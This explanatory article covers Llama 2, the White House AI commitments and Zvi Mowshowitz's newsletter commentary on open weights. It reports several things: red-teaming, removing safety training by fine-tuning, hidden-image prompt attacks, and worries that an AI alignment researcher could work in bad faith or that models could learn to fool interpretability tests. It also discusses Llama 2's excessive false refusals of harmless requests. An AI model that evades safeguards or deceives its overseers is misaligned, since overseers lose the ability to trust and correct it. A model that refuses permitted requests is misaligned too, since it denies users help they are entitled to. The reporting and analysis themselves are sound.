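# Llama 2 and the White House AI commitments of July 2023, as covered in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter

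## What happened in late July 2023 and how the newsletter covered it

Llama 2 is a family of language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, released on 18 July 2023 for almost anyone to download. The release put a capable model permanently outside Meta's control. Three days later the White House announced that seven companies developing AI (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made voluntary commitments on safety. The commitments were an attempt to get developers to accept some control without a law.

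Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer, followed the two events in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He has a mathematics degree from Columbia, played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and worked at the trading firm Jane Street. He developed the newsletter's format in weekly Covid updates in 2020 and later used it for AI. It combines dozens of short items, long quotations from other people and his own commentary. An issue usually starts with what he calls "mundane utility", the everyday usefulness of current models, which he enjoys and recommends. It then covers regulation and, finally, extinction, because Mowshowitz thinks that AI more capable than people could kill everyone. On 7 August he made that case to the economist Russ Roberts in EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023). He also thought that the public argument stays shallow because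 people assume that one must be either for technological progress or against it.

### Weights, chat models and the first LLaMA

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A model has open weights if anyone may download them, even if its licence and training data don't meet the stricter definition of open source. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's weights on servers it controls and lets customers send text and receive replies. It can therefore watch for misuse, change the model or cut off a user, which a developer can't do with copies running on other people's computers.

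Training on text alone produces a base model, which continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question with four more. To make a chat model, which answers users and refuses harmful requests, developers use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, a second model is trained on many such choices to score answers as people would, and the developer then trains the chat model to get high scores. Testers also try to make the system behave harmfully, which is called red-teaming. But someone with the weights can fine-tune the model again to remove its refusals. How much that matters depends on what the model can do, so the argument is often about frontier models, those at or beyond the most capable level available at the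 time. In July 2023 that level was GPT-4's, and Llama 2 fell short of it.

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, for non-commercial use only. Within about a week, somebody had posted them for public download, and academics and hobbyists immediately began fine-tuning the model. A Stanford group made a version called Alpaca, which was an ordinary research tool by July. *AI #21*, Mowshowitz's issue of 20 July, includes a study that used Alpaca to predict survey answers from 68,846 Americans. In *An Appllama Week in AI*, the technology blogger Jack Ivers credits the first LLaMA release with setting off an "AI March Madness". He was struck that Meta allowed commercial use of Llama 2, except by a handful of very large companies.

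The debate about AI risk also changed that spring. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training more powerful systems than GPT-4 for at least six months. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a 22-word statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

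### The issue of 20 July

Llama 2 came out on a Tuesday, and the programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted that same day about how to use it from the command line. Mowshowitz had gone to Seattle for several days and could not keep up. He opened that Thursday's newsletter, *AI #21*, subtitled "The Cup Overfloweth", by postponing coverage of four stories: Llama 2, the plans of Elon Musk's new company xAI, a profile of Anthropic in *Vox*, and the claim that GPT-4 was getting worse.

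The issue has almost nothing on Llama 2. Under the heading "No One Would Be So Stupid As To", Mowshowitz reports that "no one was in fact so stupid as to. Other than Meta", and promises to cover the release later. He also makes a passing joke near the end. He does not mention the White House commitments because they were not announced until the next day.

In the jibe, Mowshowitz assumes that releasing weights is foolish, but he takes a milder position elsewhere in the issue. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, had called for a complete ban on open-source work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at intellectual tasks in general. Mowshowitz did not support a complete ban. He saw much less danger in current models than Leahy did, though he thought there would have to be a limit somewhere.

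The issue also covers a forecasting tournament on extinction, which did not change Mowshowitz's mind about the danger of AI. In the summer of 2022, its organisers asked superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, for the odds of various disasters. They put the risk of a global catastrophe of any kind at 9%, compared with 30% on the public forecasting site Metaculus. Mowshowitz disregards the lower number because the same people thought AGI 75% likely by 2100 and yet, as far as he could see, expected it to change almost nothing, including the planet's temperature. He also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that one of their forecasts was already wrong. Their median guess for the cost of training a model by 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 had already cost $63 million, according to a leak. A bad guess about cost is weak evidence about extinction, though, and a forecaster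 might have had reasons for expecting AGI to change the world slowly.

### Jan Leike's reply

A comment on his own blog did move him. It came from Jan Leike, head of alignment at OpenAI. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. Earlier in July, OpenAI had announced a Superalignment team, with Leike as one of its leaders, to work out how to align systems smarter than people. Mowshowitz had criticised the plan. Like essentially everyone he knew, he had thought it was at least partly to build an automated alignment researcher, which would mean a safety team pushing AI capabilities forward.

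Leike replied that this was a misunderstanding. He said AI would learn to do machine learning research with or without his team, and he did not think speeding that up would help. The team's job was to make sure people could trust the first system able to do alignment research, since such a system could gain power by doing the research in bad faith. Mowshowitz called this "a huge positive update". He called the comment the best the blog had ever had, good enough to lower his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.

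Mowshowitz conceded much less about whether the plan would work. Leike compared it to writing the first compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions. Programmers build a minimal version by hand, then use it to make the next. Mowshowitz accepted the comparison but pointed out that a compiler with a hidden flaw can pass it on to its successors. Leike also argued that people need only align something about as smart as themselves, because if the smartest humans could solve the rest of the problem, so could it. But a machine that could do all that would also keep the superhuman skills that models already have, so Mowshowitz doubted that it would still be "about as smart as us". If it weren't, people would be aligning something smarter than themselves.

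They got further on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Mowshowitz had warned that testing models with interpretability tools can end up selecting for models that fool the tools. Leike replied that if developers submit one model a week and get back only a pass or a fail, the process leaks at most one bit a week, or 52 bits a year, which allows very little selection. Mowshowitz thought this was exactly the right way to look at it, but he cautioned that the bound holds only while the answer stays at pass or fail, and that developers will be strongly tempted to ask for more.

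Leike and Mowshowitz disagreed most deeply about how much could be learned from testing on GPT-5, which had not yet been released. Leike wanted to try his techniques on it, reasoning that methods meant for an automated researcher have to start working at some point along the way. Mowshowitz expected that if GPT-5 was no more dangerous than GPT-4, the hard parts of the problem would be mostly absent from it. Success would then be weak evidence about the system that mattered, and the techniques that worked best on GPT-5 might be the ones that failed later.

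The writer David Chapman thought the whole project looked like public relations. OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing power to it, and Chapman suggested that this was a cheap way to placate worried employees. Mowshowitz replied that even this would be rather good news, since it meant those employees had enough influence to be worth placating. Leike had clarified the team's intentions, but only OpenAI's promise guaranteed the resources. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, within days of his resignation.

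### Regulators in Washington, Beijing and New York

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had opened an investigation of OpenAI the week before. In a 20-page demand for records, the agency asked how OpenAI obtained training data and handled personal information, what complaints it had received about false or harmful statements, and what it had done about them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the request had begun with a leak and said he was confident that the company followed the law.

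Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noticed that most of the hundreds of questions concerned OpenAI's processes rather than technical details. He approved, because he thinks safety depends on how an organisation behaves as well as on what its model does. Mowshowitz thought the questions created a bad incentive. One asks OpenAI to describe in detail how far it has monitored, detected and investigated false statements about individuals. A company that expects such a request, he argues, will design its safety procedures to sound good on paper. It may also choose not to investigate a problem, because an investigation creates documents that the agency can demand. Meanwhile, nothing in the inquiry would stop anyone from building a dangerous frontier model.

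Mowshowitz's argument is about incentives, and he gives no example of OpenAI looking away from problems. An investigator also has few other ways to learn whether a company ignored complaints. Still, the worry applies to any scheme in which companies report on their own safety work, and the White House was about to announce one.

Mowshowitz also quoted Article 4 of China's new rules for generative AI services, which requires providers to uphold "the core values of socialism", produce nothing that incites subversion or damages the national image, and take effective steps against discrimination, starting with the choice of training data. He thought full enforcement would be prohibitive for developers. He could not tell whether the rules would take effect, and found nobody interested in discussing it. Chinese regulators had published them on 13 July as interim measures, and they took effect on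 15 August.

The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 18 July, the day Llama 2 was released. Yi Zeng, a Chinese scientist, told the Council that humanity had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect humans, and proposed that it consider a working group on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that even the technology's creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks. Mowshowitz allowed that all this might be cheap talk, but asked, "Where is our similar cheap talk?" He thought the statements were better than what the United States was doing.

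### The White House announcement and issue 22

The next day, the White House announced commitments from seven AI companies. The companies promised, among other things, to test their systems before release, protect unreleased model weights and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. They faced no penalty if they failed to do so.

Marking had also come up in *AI #21*, in a conversation between Representative Dan Crenshaw and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky at first thought a labelling law would mean policing the graphics chips in people's homes. Crenshaw replied that many laws are useful without being enforced everywhere, and Yudkowsky conceded the point. Mowshowitz distinguished rules that help at the margin, such as labelling, from limits on very large training runs, which he thought governments would have to actually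 enforce for people to survive.

Mowshowitz covered Llama 2 on 26 July in a separate post, "Llama We Doing This Again?". He judged the model itself mostly harmless but considered the practice of releasing weights dangerous. *AI #22*, subtitled "Into the Weeds", followed on 27 July and covered more of the backlog, including xAI.

Mowshowitz's answer to whether GPT-4 had got worse was "Mostly no". Researchers had found that its success rate at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between March and June. Narayanan showed that they had tested it only on primes, so a change in the model's usual answer could look like the loss of a skill it had never had. The model's behaviour had still changed, which could break software built on the old answers. A company that keeps its model's weights can cause this problem for customers by changing the model, but a downloaded copy of Llama 2 changes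 only if its owner alters it.

Mowshowitz gives the White House commitments their own heading in *AI #22* and describes them in the contents list as "A foundation for the future." He was warier of the Frontier Model Forum, a joint safety body that several of the same companies had just announced, which he said could be "what we need" or could be "cheap talk."

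## How Llama 2 was trained, tested and licensed

Meta released Llama 2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, or weights. A model with more parameters is usually more capable but needs more expensive hardware. Each size came as a base model and as a chat model, Llama 2-Chat. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper Meta published with the weights, also gives results for a 34-billion-parameter model, which Meta held back because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently.

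### The base model

The base models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, 40% more than Meta had used for the first LLaMA. The text came from public sources, and about 90% of it was in English. None came from Facebook or Meta's other products. Mowshowitz found it strange that Meta didn't use data from its own products, its one big advantage over its rivals. The context length, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, doubled to 4,096 tokens.

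Touvron and colleagues compared the largest base model with OpenAI's models on several standard tests. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Llama 2, 70 billion | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 68.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 56.8 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 29.9 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

Llama 2 nearly matched GPT-3.5 on the first two tests and was far behind it at programming. GPT-4 was well ahead on all three.

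### From base model to chat model

Meta began by fine-tuning the base model on example prompts with good answers. It first used public collections, then found that a small number of carefully written examples worked better than millions of mixed quality, and stopped collecting them at 27,540. When the researchers compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own, the model's were often just as good. Meta therefore decided to put more of its annotators' effort into comparing answers than into writing them.

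The annotators wrote the prompts for these comparisons and chose between two answers from different versions of the model. They also marked how much better the chosen answer was, from "significantly" down to "negligibly". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. It collected judgements of helpfulness and safety separately because an answer can be both helpful and unsafe, such as detailed instructions for making a bomb.

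From these choices Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A reward model is a copy of the chat model altered to produce a score instead of text. Training tries to minimise this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

r_c is the score of the chosen answer, r_r is the score of the rejected one, and m is a margin that grows with the strength of the annotator's preference. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher and there is no margin, the loss is 0.13 and the reward model hardly changes. With a margin of 3, a value Meta tried for answers that annotators called significantly better, the same 2-point gap gives a loss of 1.31, and training pushes the two scores further apart.

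The finished reward models predicted people's preferences only roughly. On comparisons kept out of training, the safety model matched the annotators' choices 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%, where guessing would give 50%. When the annotators had a strong preference, those figures rose to 94.3% for the safety model and 80.7% for the helpfulness model.

Meta then used the scores to train five successive versions of the chat model. At first it used rejection sampling. The 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on the answer the reward model scored highest. Meta also fine-tuned the smaller models on these answers. The third version became worse at rhyming, which Meta fixed by adding the best answers from earlier versions back into the training data.

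Later Meta added a second method, proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the weights repeatedly as the model writes new answers and receives scores for them. It subtracts a penalty from the score when the model drifts too far from its starting point, because a model can otherwise learn to earn high scores with answers that people dislike. Meta used the safety score for any prompt it had tagged as risky and any answer that scored below 0.15 on safety, and the helpfulness score for the rest. At that cut-off, the safety score caught only 55% of unsafe answers, though 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

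Early versions also stopped following their instructions after a few turns. A model told to act as Oscar Wilde, for example, would drop the role. Meta's remedy, Ghost Attention, changes the training data. The researchers attached the instruction to every user message in a conversation and had the latest model answer. They then deleted the instruction from all but the first message and fine-tuned the model on the result, ignoring its errors on the earlier turns.

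One test checked whether the model remembered a persona or hobby from the first message. Without Ghost Attention, it succeeded every time at turn 2, 10% of the time at turn 4 and never at turn 6. With Ghost Attention, it succeeded every time up to turn 20, where the test stopped. Mowshowitz described the improvement as marginal, which is hard to reconcile with those figures, though the test was narrow.

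### Safety training and red-teaming

Meta did not filter toxic text out of the base model's training data because its researchers wanted people to be able to use the model for tasks such as detecting hate speech. They also observed that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful language about minority groups, 24.6% of the 70-billion-parameter base model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01% of the chat model's. Anyone could download either model, but Meta told developers to deploy the base model only after significant safety training of their own.

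For the chat model, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and then wrote safe answers to them. After a few thousand of these, Meta switched to comparisons. It also used context distillation, which meant putting a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt, collecting the model's answer, and training the model to give that answer without the line. This sometimes made good answers vague, so Meta kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

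More than 350 people red-teamed the models, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Over several rounds, the number of prompts that drew a violating response from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour. Meta also tested whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues report that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated", and give no further detail.

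Mowshowitz accepted that this was progress but thought the model was still unsafe, since testers kept finding ways past its safeguards. He also pointed out that sending prompts is a realistic test for a closed model like GPT-4 but not for Llama 2, which people can fine-tune. If the testers couldn't alter the weights, he argued, they had left out the first thing a determined attacker would try. His objection seems sound, since the paper describes many kinds of hostile prompt but doesn't mention any attempt to undo the safety training by fine-tuning.

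### The comparisons with ChatGPT

Meta tested the safety of its chat models and others on about 2,000 hostile prompts. Three raters judged each answer, and the majority decided whether it was a violation. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than that of ChatGPT (a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5). Mowshowitz read the rates off the chart as roughly 4% for Llama 2 and 7% for ChatGPT. He reasoned that either Meta had become better than OpenAI at resisting hostile prompts or its model was extremely cautious, and he would bet on caution.

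The paper partly supports him. Falcon, an open model from another developer, had about as few violations as the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, largely because its answers were short and not very helpful. The researchers also warn that their content standards probably favour Llama 2-Chat.

Human raters compared the helpfulness of answers to about 4,000 prompts. The 70-billion-parameter chat model beat ChatGPT on 36% of them, tied on 31.5% and lost on 32.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, and coding was Llama 2's weak point. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, Llama 2 won more than 60% of the time.

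Mowshowitz trusted the human raters more and treated even the near-tie they found as an upper limit. He rated Llama 2 at about "3.4 GPTs", on a scale where GPT-3.5 is 3.5 and GPT-4 is 4. He would have given it 3.5 if he had left out coding, but Jim Fan, an AI scientist at Nvidia, had reported that it was worse at coding.

He also suspected Meta of choosing its comparisons to look good, because it had compared Llama 2 with open models on one set of tests and with closed models on another. There may be an innocent reason, since Meta took its GPT figures from OpenAI's own report and could only use the tests reported there. Mowshowitz seems to have misread another comparison, in which Meta's models beat GPT-4. He objected that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was plainly not superior to GPT-4, but Meta was comparing how well reward models predicted its annotators' preferences, and it had trained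 its own models to do that.

### How often Llama 2 refused harmless requests

A model can avoid violations by refusing anything that looks risky, so Meta also measured false refusals. It trained six variants with different amounts of safety data, from none to all of its roughly 100,000 examples. As the amount of safety data increased, the average helpfulness score stayed about the same, but false refusals went up.

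The researchers used a classifier to find refusals in the model's answers to ordinary requests from the helpfulness dataset. When trained on all the safety data, the model falsely refused about 0.05% of these requests, or eight cases. Mowshowitz wrote that he "flat out" did not believe this figure. He doubted that even two people would agree that often about which requests were harmful.

As a reader pointed out, Meta had claimed the 0.05% only for the helpfulness dataset, where the reader thought it might well be true. The second dataset held 210 borderline prompts, which the researchers had designed to look dangerous but be harmless, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas crack, which is a sweet. The false refusal rate on these prompts rose from 15% to 27% as the amount of safety data increased.

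The model trained on all the safety data would wrongly refuse about 5 of every 10,000 ordinary requests and about 2,700 of every 10,000 borderline ones, so how often a user is wrongly refused depends on the mix. If one request in a hundred were borderline, then out of 10,000 requests the model would refuse about 27 of the 100 borderline ones and 5 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. That makes 32 false refusals, or 0.32%, more than six times the figure that Mowshowitz attacked.

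The count also depends on what the researchers call a refusal. In one of their examples, a user asks whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because Republicans are fat and lazy. Before context distillation, the model explained that the symbol came from a nineteenth-century cartoonist. Afterward, it lectured the user about stereotypes instead. The researchers label the second answer "vague", but Mowshowitz counts it as a refusal because it withholds what the user asked for. If the classifier missed many answers like that, 0.05% is too low even for ordinary requests.

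Other examples suggest that the model reacted to single words. It refused to explain how to make "a bomb drink" for a party and mistook a question about "sex in a pan", a dessert, for one about sex. Users also found that Llama 2 refused to speak Arabic on the site of the search company Perplexity, citing the language's history and associations. Mowshowitz cautioned that Perplexity's software might have caused this, and that these were the worst cases the internet had found in over a week. Meta conceded that its safety training sometimes "goes too far".

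Another reader thought the refusals could make people less safe. "Uncensored" versions of Llama 2 were already easy to find, and a harmless user tired of being refused had a good reason to switch to one.

Other models also had this problem. *OR-Bench* (2024), a later test of 32 models including Llama 2, found that most of them became better at rejecting toxic prompts but, as a result, rejected more harmless ones too. Ollama, which makes software for running open models, said in *Llama 3 is not very censored* (2024) that Meta's Llama 3 had less than a third as many false refusals as Llama 2.

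### The licence

Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* lets anyone who accepts its terms use, copy, alter and redistribute the model for free, including in commercial products. The main exception is that a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. As Fortune (2023) pointed out, that month was June 2023, so a company that passed the threshold later would not need to ask. Fortune saw the clause as a way to exclude rivals and mentioned ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

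The licence also bars all users from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, unless that model derives from Llama 2. They must follow an acceptable use policy, which forbids crime, malware, disinformation and passing off the model's output as human. The policy also bans use in whole areas of work, including the military, weapons, controlled drugs and the operation of critical infrastructure.

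If a licensee breaks these terms, Meta can end the licence, and the licensee must then delete the model. Meta gives an email address for reporting violations, but Mowshowitz had no idea how it would enforce the policy. One early applicant got access about 20 minutes after filling in a form that didn't ask what the model was for.

Meta called Llama 2 open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, asked it to stop in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*. It found that the user threshold discriminated against groups of people and the acceptable use policy against fields of work, both of which the definition forbids. It argued that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out to be valuable, and that a ban on work with controlled drugs or critical infrastructure could block some very beneficial ones. The Decoder reported in *Meta's LLaMa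 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* that EleutherAI, a nonprofit that releases its own language models, agreed that Llama 2 was not open source but welcomed Meta's most permissive licence yet.

The ban on using Llama 2 to improve other models could limit safety research. Researchers could still study and fine-tune Llama 2 itself, but one open-source developer listed common projects that the ban could prevent if they involved another family of models. For example, a researcher might want Llama 2 to judge another model's answers during training, or to write training data for a smaller model as an inexpensive first test of a safety technique. Even using Llama 2 to label what the parts of another model do could break the terms if the labels later helped someone improve that model.

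The developer expected many individuals to ignore the ban, as they had ignored the first LLaMA's terms, and thought the legal risk was mainly to organisations that Meta might want to sue. Another participant doubted that Meta could license weights at all, since no human author chooses the numbers. If so, the terms would restrict careful laboratories much more than people intent on misuse.

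## The dispute over releasing the weights

Much of the argument over Llama 2 was about whether Meta should keep releasing weights as its models improved, which both sides could see it intended to do. Their arguments are easier to judge now than in July 2023, because Meta has since released the weights of far stronger models and withheld others.

### The case for release

When Meta announced Llama 2, it argued that outside developers and researchers would stress-test an open model and fix its problems quickly. It also published a statement of support from people in business, universities and policy, who said openness would bring scrutiny and trust and give more people a stake in how AI develops.

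The argument for releasing the weights is strongest for research. Researchers studying a closed model see only the replies its owner lets through, and the owner can change the model before anyone repeats the experiment, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. With the weights, they can examine the model's inner workings, alter the model and keep a fixed copy.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, worried more that a few American companies would control the AI assistants through which he expected people to get most of their information. He thought this would be bad for democracy and cultural diversity. He also thought current language models were much too limited to threaten humanity, so he saw little danger to weigh against the benefits of releasing the weights.

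*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues from history that large differences in power have led to violence and to the subservience of whole societies. It says that safety rules that concentrate AI in a few hands would create such a difference, and that governments should regulate risky uses of AI instead. The essay also predicts that people with many kinds of expertise will help spot and counter threats, as they do in cybersecurity.

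Open weights also matter to ordinary users. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from Astral Codex Ten, points out that users can truly own an AI only if its weights are open, because a company that rents out access can restrict it at any time.

Meta also had a commercial reason. Hyperdimensional's *Llama 3.1 and the Path Forward* explains that Meta doesn't make its money from selling AI models, so it gains if models become cheap and plentiful. That would lower the price of OpenAI's and Anthropic's main product. Meta's arguments could still be right, but this motive suggests that it might become less open if it started charging for its own models.

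### The case against

Mowshowitz objected mainly that nobody can recall or patch a model after its release. If someone finds a dangerous use for Llama 2, Meta can publish a corrected version, but people who want the model for that use will keep the old one.

For the same reason, Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with ordinary open-source software, which is often safer because so many people inspect it. A security hole in the Linux operating system hurts the people running it, so they are glad to install the fix. But a scammer doesn't consider it a fault when a model writes scams. Scrutiny helps when users want the problem fixed, and Mowshowitz thought that people putting AI to its worst uses often would not.

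His complaint that Meta's red team had apparently only sent prompts to a model that others could retrain is part of the same argument. He raised another reason against releasing weights in *AI #22*, where he covered a method of hiding instructions to a chatbot inside an image. Narayanan had pointed out that attackers need the weights to find such images, because they have to calculate how each small change to the input would affect the model. Mowshowitz asked whether this was "a strong argument for never open sourcing model weights". He made the remark only in passing, and never releasing weights would be a much stricter rule than he proposed elsewhere.

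Mowshowitz also worried that the release would set a precedent, strengthen the open-source ecosystem around AI, spread a technology that governments might come to race over, and lead Meta towards "an ever-more dangerous set of future releases". But he called the model itself "both inevitable and harmless" for now. He thought it would give people useful tools, and that if something did go wrong, it might alert the public while the damage was still small.

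Connor Leahy proposed a much stricter rule, a ban on open-source AGI work. He also wanted strict liability for harm from AI, under which a developer pays for the damage even if it was careful. Mowshowitz agreed that liability should be stronger, but he wanted to forbid releases only above some level of capability. Under Leahy's ban, nobody would need to measure how dangerous a model is, though someone would still have to decide what counts as work on AGI. The public would also lose harmless models along with the dangerous ones. Mowshowitz's limit would keep the harmless models available, but only if someone can tell in advance which ones they are.

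### Whether safeguards survive release

Llama 2's base models had no safety training, and people can remove the safety training from a chat model whose weights are public. One reader complained that Mowshowitz kept writing about removing it when anyone could download the base model. Another replied that the chat models might still be more dangerous, since they are easier to direct towards a particular goal.

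Safeguards help developers who want them. A company building a homework helper would want it to refuse obscene requests, and Meta supplied separate filters for this with later Llama models. Mowshowitz accepted that the filters were useful, but nobody can force people to run them.

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Meta reported that the model gave people "insignificant uplift" with cyberattacks or chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz replied in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* that this result would count only if the testers had used a version without safeguards, and even then only in part, because people would keep improving the model after its release. He was still more than 99% confident that the model was safe enough, but he based this on what he knew about other models of similar ability. He doubted that Meta's tests would have caught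 a danger if there had been one.

His standard seems right for any harm a determined attacker might cause. If safeguards can't be relied on after release, the decision to publish depends on what the model can do without them and how much of that people could already do by other means.

### How much danger a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. A model adds no marginal risk when it gives a criminal only help that a search engine would also provide.

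In early 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models. A researcher first names a specific threat, then works out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The researcher then asks how much risk open models add, how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and which assumptions the answer depends on. The group found that earlier studies of misuse had usually left out some of these steps, and that there was too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was.

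The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, came to a similar view that July. It neither recommended nor ruled out restricting open weights, and it advised the government to collect evidence and be ready to act.

In the discussion of Llama 3.1, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, said that most of the real attacks he knew of that involved a language model had used GPT-4. Attackers, like everyone else, usually want the better model. He thought the largest Llama 3.1 might be the first open model they would prefer, because OpenAI can shut down a customer's malicious version of GPT-4 and Meta can't do that with Llama. If he was right, open models add little danger while they are far behind closed ones, and add more as they catch up.

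*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* is one of the few attempts to put a number on the danger. It estimates that releasing the weights of models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year, averaged over the possible outcomes. It weighs this against the possibility that open models, by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do, could lower the risk of an AI takeover that kills most or all of humanity.

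With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 80,000 chance of everyone dying amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. If a year of open releases reduced the risk of extinction by more than that, it would prevent more expected deaths than it caused. But if the releases raised the risk by the same amount, by helping more groups build dangerous systems, the expected deaths would double. Nobody can measure changes that small, so people who agree on the 100,000 can still disagree about whether to release.

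By 2026 the argument had moved to cybersecurity. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls that many people had expected disinformation to make open text models too dangerous at some point between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but this didn't happen because spreading disinformation had other bottlenecks. Open image models did become too dangerous, since anyone can now use them to make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Lambert defends open models but accepts that cyberattacks might make releases above some level "morally grey".

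Keeping the weights closed also makes it harder for the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software to find their own bugs. They need strong models for this, and one programmer complained that maintainers can't get access unless a company admits them to a special programme. Attackers, meanwhile, can find another way to use a strong model or train an open one for the purpose.

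Zuckerberg made a broader version of this argument in 2024, when he said wide access to AI would help defenders keep attackers in check. Mowshowitz replied that Meta can protect its own social networks because its tools are better than the attackers', an advantage it would lose if everyone had the same tools. Both arguments have some force, since an open model helps a volunteer who has none a lot, but a company that already has a better model gains nothing when its attackers get one too.

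The marginal risk of a release also depends on what other developers have published. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so an American company that releases a weaker one gives attackers little they don't already have. This is a good defence of a single release, but every developer except the leader can use it, and the leader can make a similar argument if it expects someone else to catch up soon.

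### How Meta's policy changed

Meta kept releasing models after Llama 2, as Mowshowitz had feared. By the end of August 2023, he had written in *AI #27* that Meta would open source all Llamas "no matter what". In November, he used the heading "Open Source AI is Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This" in *AI #38*.

In a July 2024 passage quoted in Strange Loop Canon's *LLMs breach a threshold*, Zuckerberg admitted that Llama 2 had matched only an older generation of models, but he expected Llama to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025. He also argued that China would steal the weights of closed models anyway, so keeping them secret would gain America little.

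Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, answered that releasing the weights gives them to everybody, while a thief would keep them to himself. He added that weights are easier to guard than ideas or code because the files are hundreds of gigabytes. Mowshowitz thought that if Zuckerberg was right that nobody can protect a model once it exists, then people who want to keep a dangerous one out of the wrong hands have to prevent anyone from building it.

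Mowshowitz thought Llama 3.1 did more good than harm, at least leaving aside America's lead over its rivals. But he was dismayed that Zuckerberg seemed ready to keep releasing models however dangerous they became. He saw "every reason to think" Meta would continue until someone stopped it, though he hoped this was just talk.

A year later, nobody had stopped Meta from releasing weights, but it changed course. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Business probably mattered as well. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* reported that Llama had disappointed the industry and that Meta had hired a new team to build models it could keep proprietary and charge for. Meta announced the first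 of these, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark* and did not release its weights.

On 10 August Zuckerberg returned to the subject of openness in a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that a few institutions must control it. Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Zuckerberg also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, arguing that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. In 2023, however, Llama 2's licence forbade people to use its outputs to improve rival models.

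On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limit on users and no list of banned uses. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the licence a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". He ran an 18-gigabyte version on his own computer and thought the size suited any machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

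Meta also promised developers access to a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, and published the weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that they are the same model. It has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says that it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the company's own thresholds for the most severe risks. Meta released the weights with test results in a summary document while the full evaluation report was still to come, which is an odd order for a decision it can't reverse. The licence is narrower than Glimmer's, with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms".

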